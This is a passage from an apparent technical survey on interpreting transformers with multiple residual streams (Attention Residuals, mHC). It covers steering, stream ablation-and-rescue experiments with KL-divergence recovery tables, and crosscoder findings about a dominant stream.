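Attention Residuals has no running state to decode. One can decode the average that layer $l$ reads, but the weights in that average are learned for layer $l$'s own computation, so they are a poor guide to what the final output will use. A tuned lens could learn to correct for this, but it would then be doing more of the model's computation itself.

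In an ordinary transformer, a steering vector added to the residual stream carries through to every later layer. With full Attention Residuals, each layer reads the stored outputs of earlier layers, so a vector added to one layer's input affects later layers only through that layer's output. To reach all later layers directly, one has to add the vector to a stored output. With hyper-connections, one has to choose a stream or add the vector to all of them.

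### Ablate and Rescue

In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) ran the first causal tests of this kind on separate streams. No public mHC model existed, so they trained and released one with 781 million weights and four streams, numbered 0 to 3.

The first analysis compared the streams within each layer using CKA. By layer 12 the streams had split into two groups, with similar states within each group, and this split faded towards the last layer. The analysis used CKA rather than cosine similarity, which would also have been reasonable here because mHC streams share coordinates.

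They then replaced one stream's state with its state from a slightly different prompt. Streams 0 and 2 had more effect on the prediction than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 kept its effect into the middle layers. The model passed a knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 test prompts, so they measured the change in its whole predicted distribution instead of its accuracy.

For the main experiment, they ran the model normally and stored its states and mixing matrices. They set two of the four streams to zero at one layer, kept the stored mixing matrices fixed, and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. Then they restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the damage this repaired:

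$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\text{one stream restored})}{\mathrm{KL}(\text{both streams zeroed})}$$

The table gives the average recovery over layers, in percent:

| Streams zeroed | Recovery with the first restored | Recovery with the second restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4 | 58.7 |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6 | 74.8 |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1 | 66.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6 | 82.4 |
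| 2 and 3 | 72.8 | 71.5 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, since restoring either one repairs most of the damage. Restoring stream 3 repairs about 16 points more than restoring stream 1, although their states are fairly similar, so similar representations don't guarantee that two streams matter equally to the output. They found no pair in which neither stream was enough alone but both together were.

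Stream 1 is clearly the least useful, since restoring it repairs the least in every pair that includes it. The evidence that streams 0 and 2 are specially matched is weaker, because streams 2 and 3 repair each other's loss even more evenly. The architecture should also produce high recovery, because the write weights in mHC are always positive. Every layer therefore writes to every stream to some extent, and the two streams that were not zeroed still hold most of the information. Fixing the mixing matrices isolates the effect of zeroing streams but leaves out how the model would have rerouted its streams in response.

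Results differ in other small models. Yu and colleagues trained a two-stream mHC model with 0.5 billion weights and repeated the test, zeroing both streams and restoring one. In the late layers, restoring either stream alone recovered most of the output. At several middle layers, restoring only stream 1 was worse than restoring neither.

Alimaskina and colleagues found that one of the four streams dominated, supplying most of each layer's input, receiving most of its output, and growing much longer than the others. They also trained crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that describe all four streams at a layer with one shared set of features. From layer 4 onward, most features were strongest in the dominant stream. If this holds in larger models, an analyst could learn a lot by identifying the dominant stream and studying it with the usual tools.

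They suspected that the identical starting copies let a small early advantage for one stream grow with depth, so they multiplied each copy of the embedding, entry by entry, by its own learned vector. The streams' lengths became more even, and in the large mHC model perplexity on held-out web text fell from 24.61 to 22.78. The fix also changes how one has to interpret the model, because each stream now contains a differently stretched embedding that no longer points in exactly the same direction in all of them.
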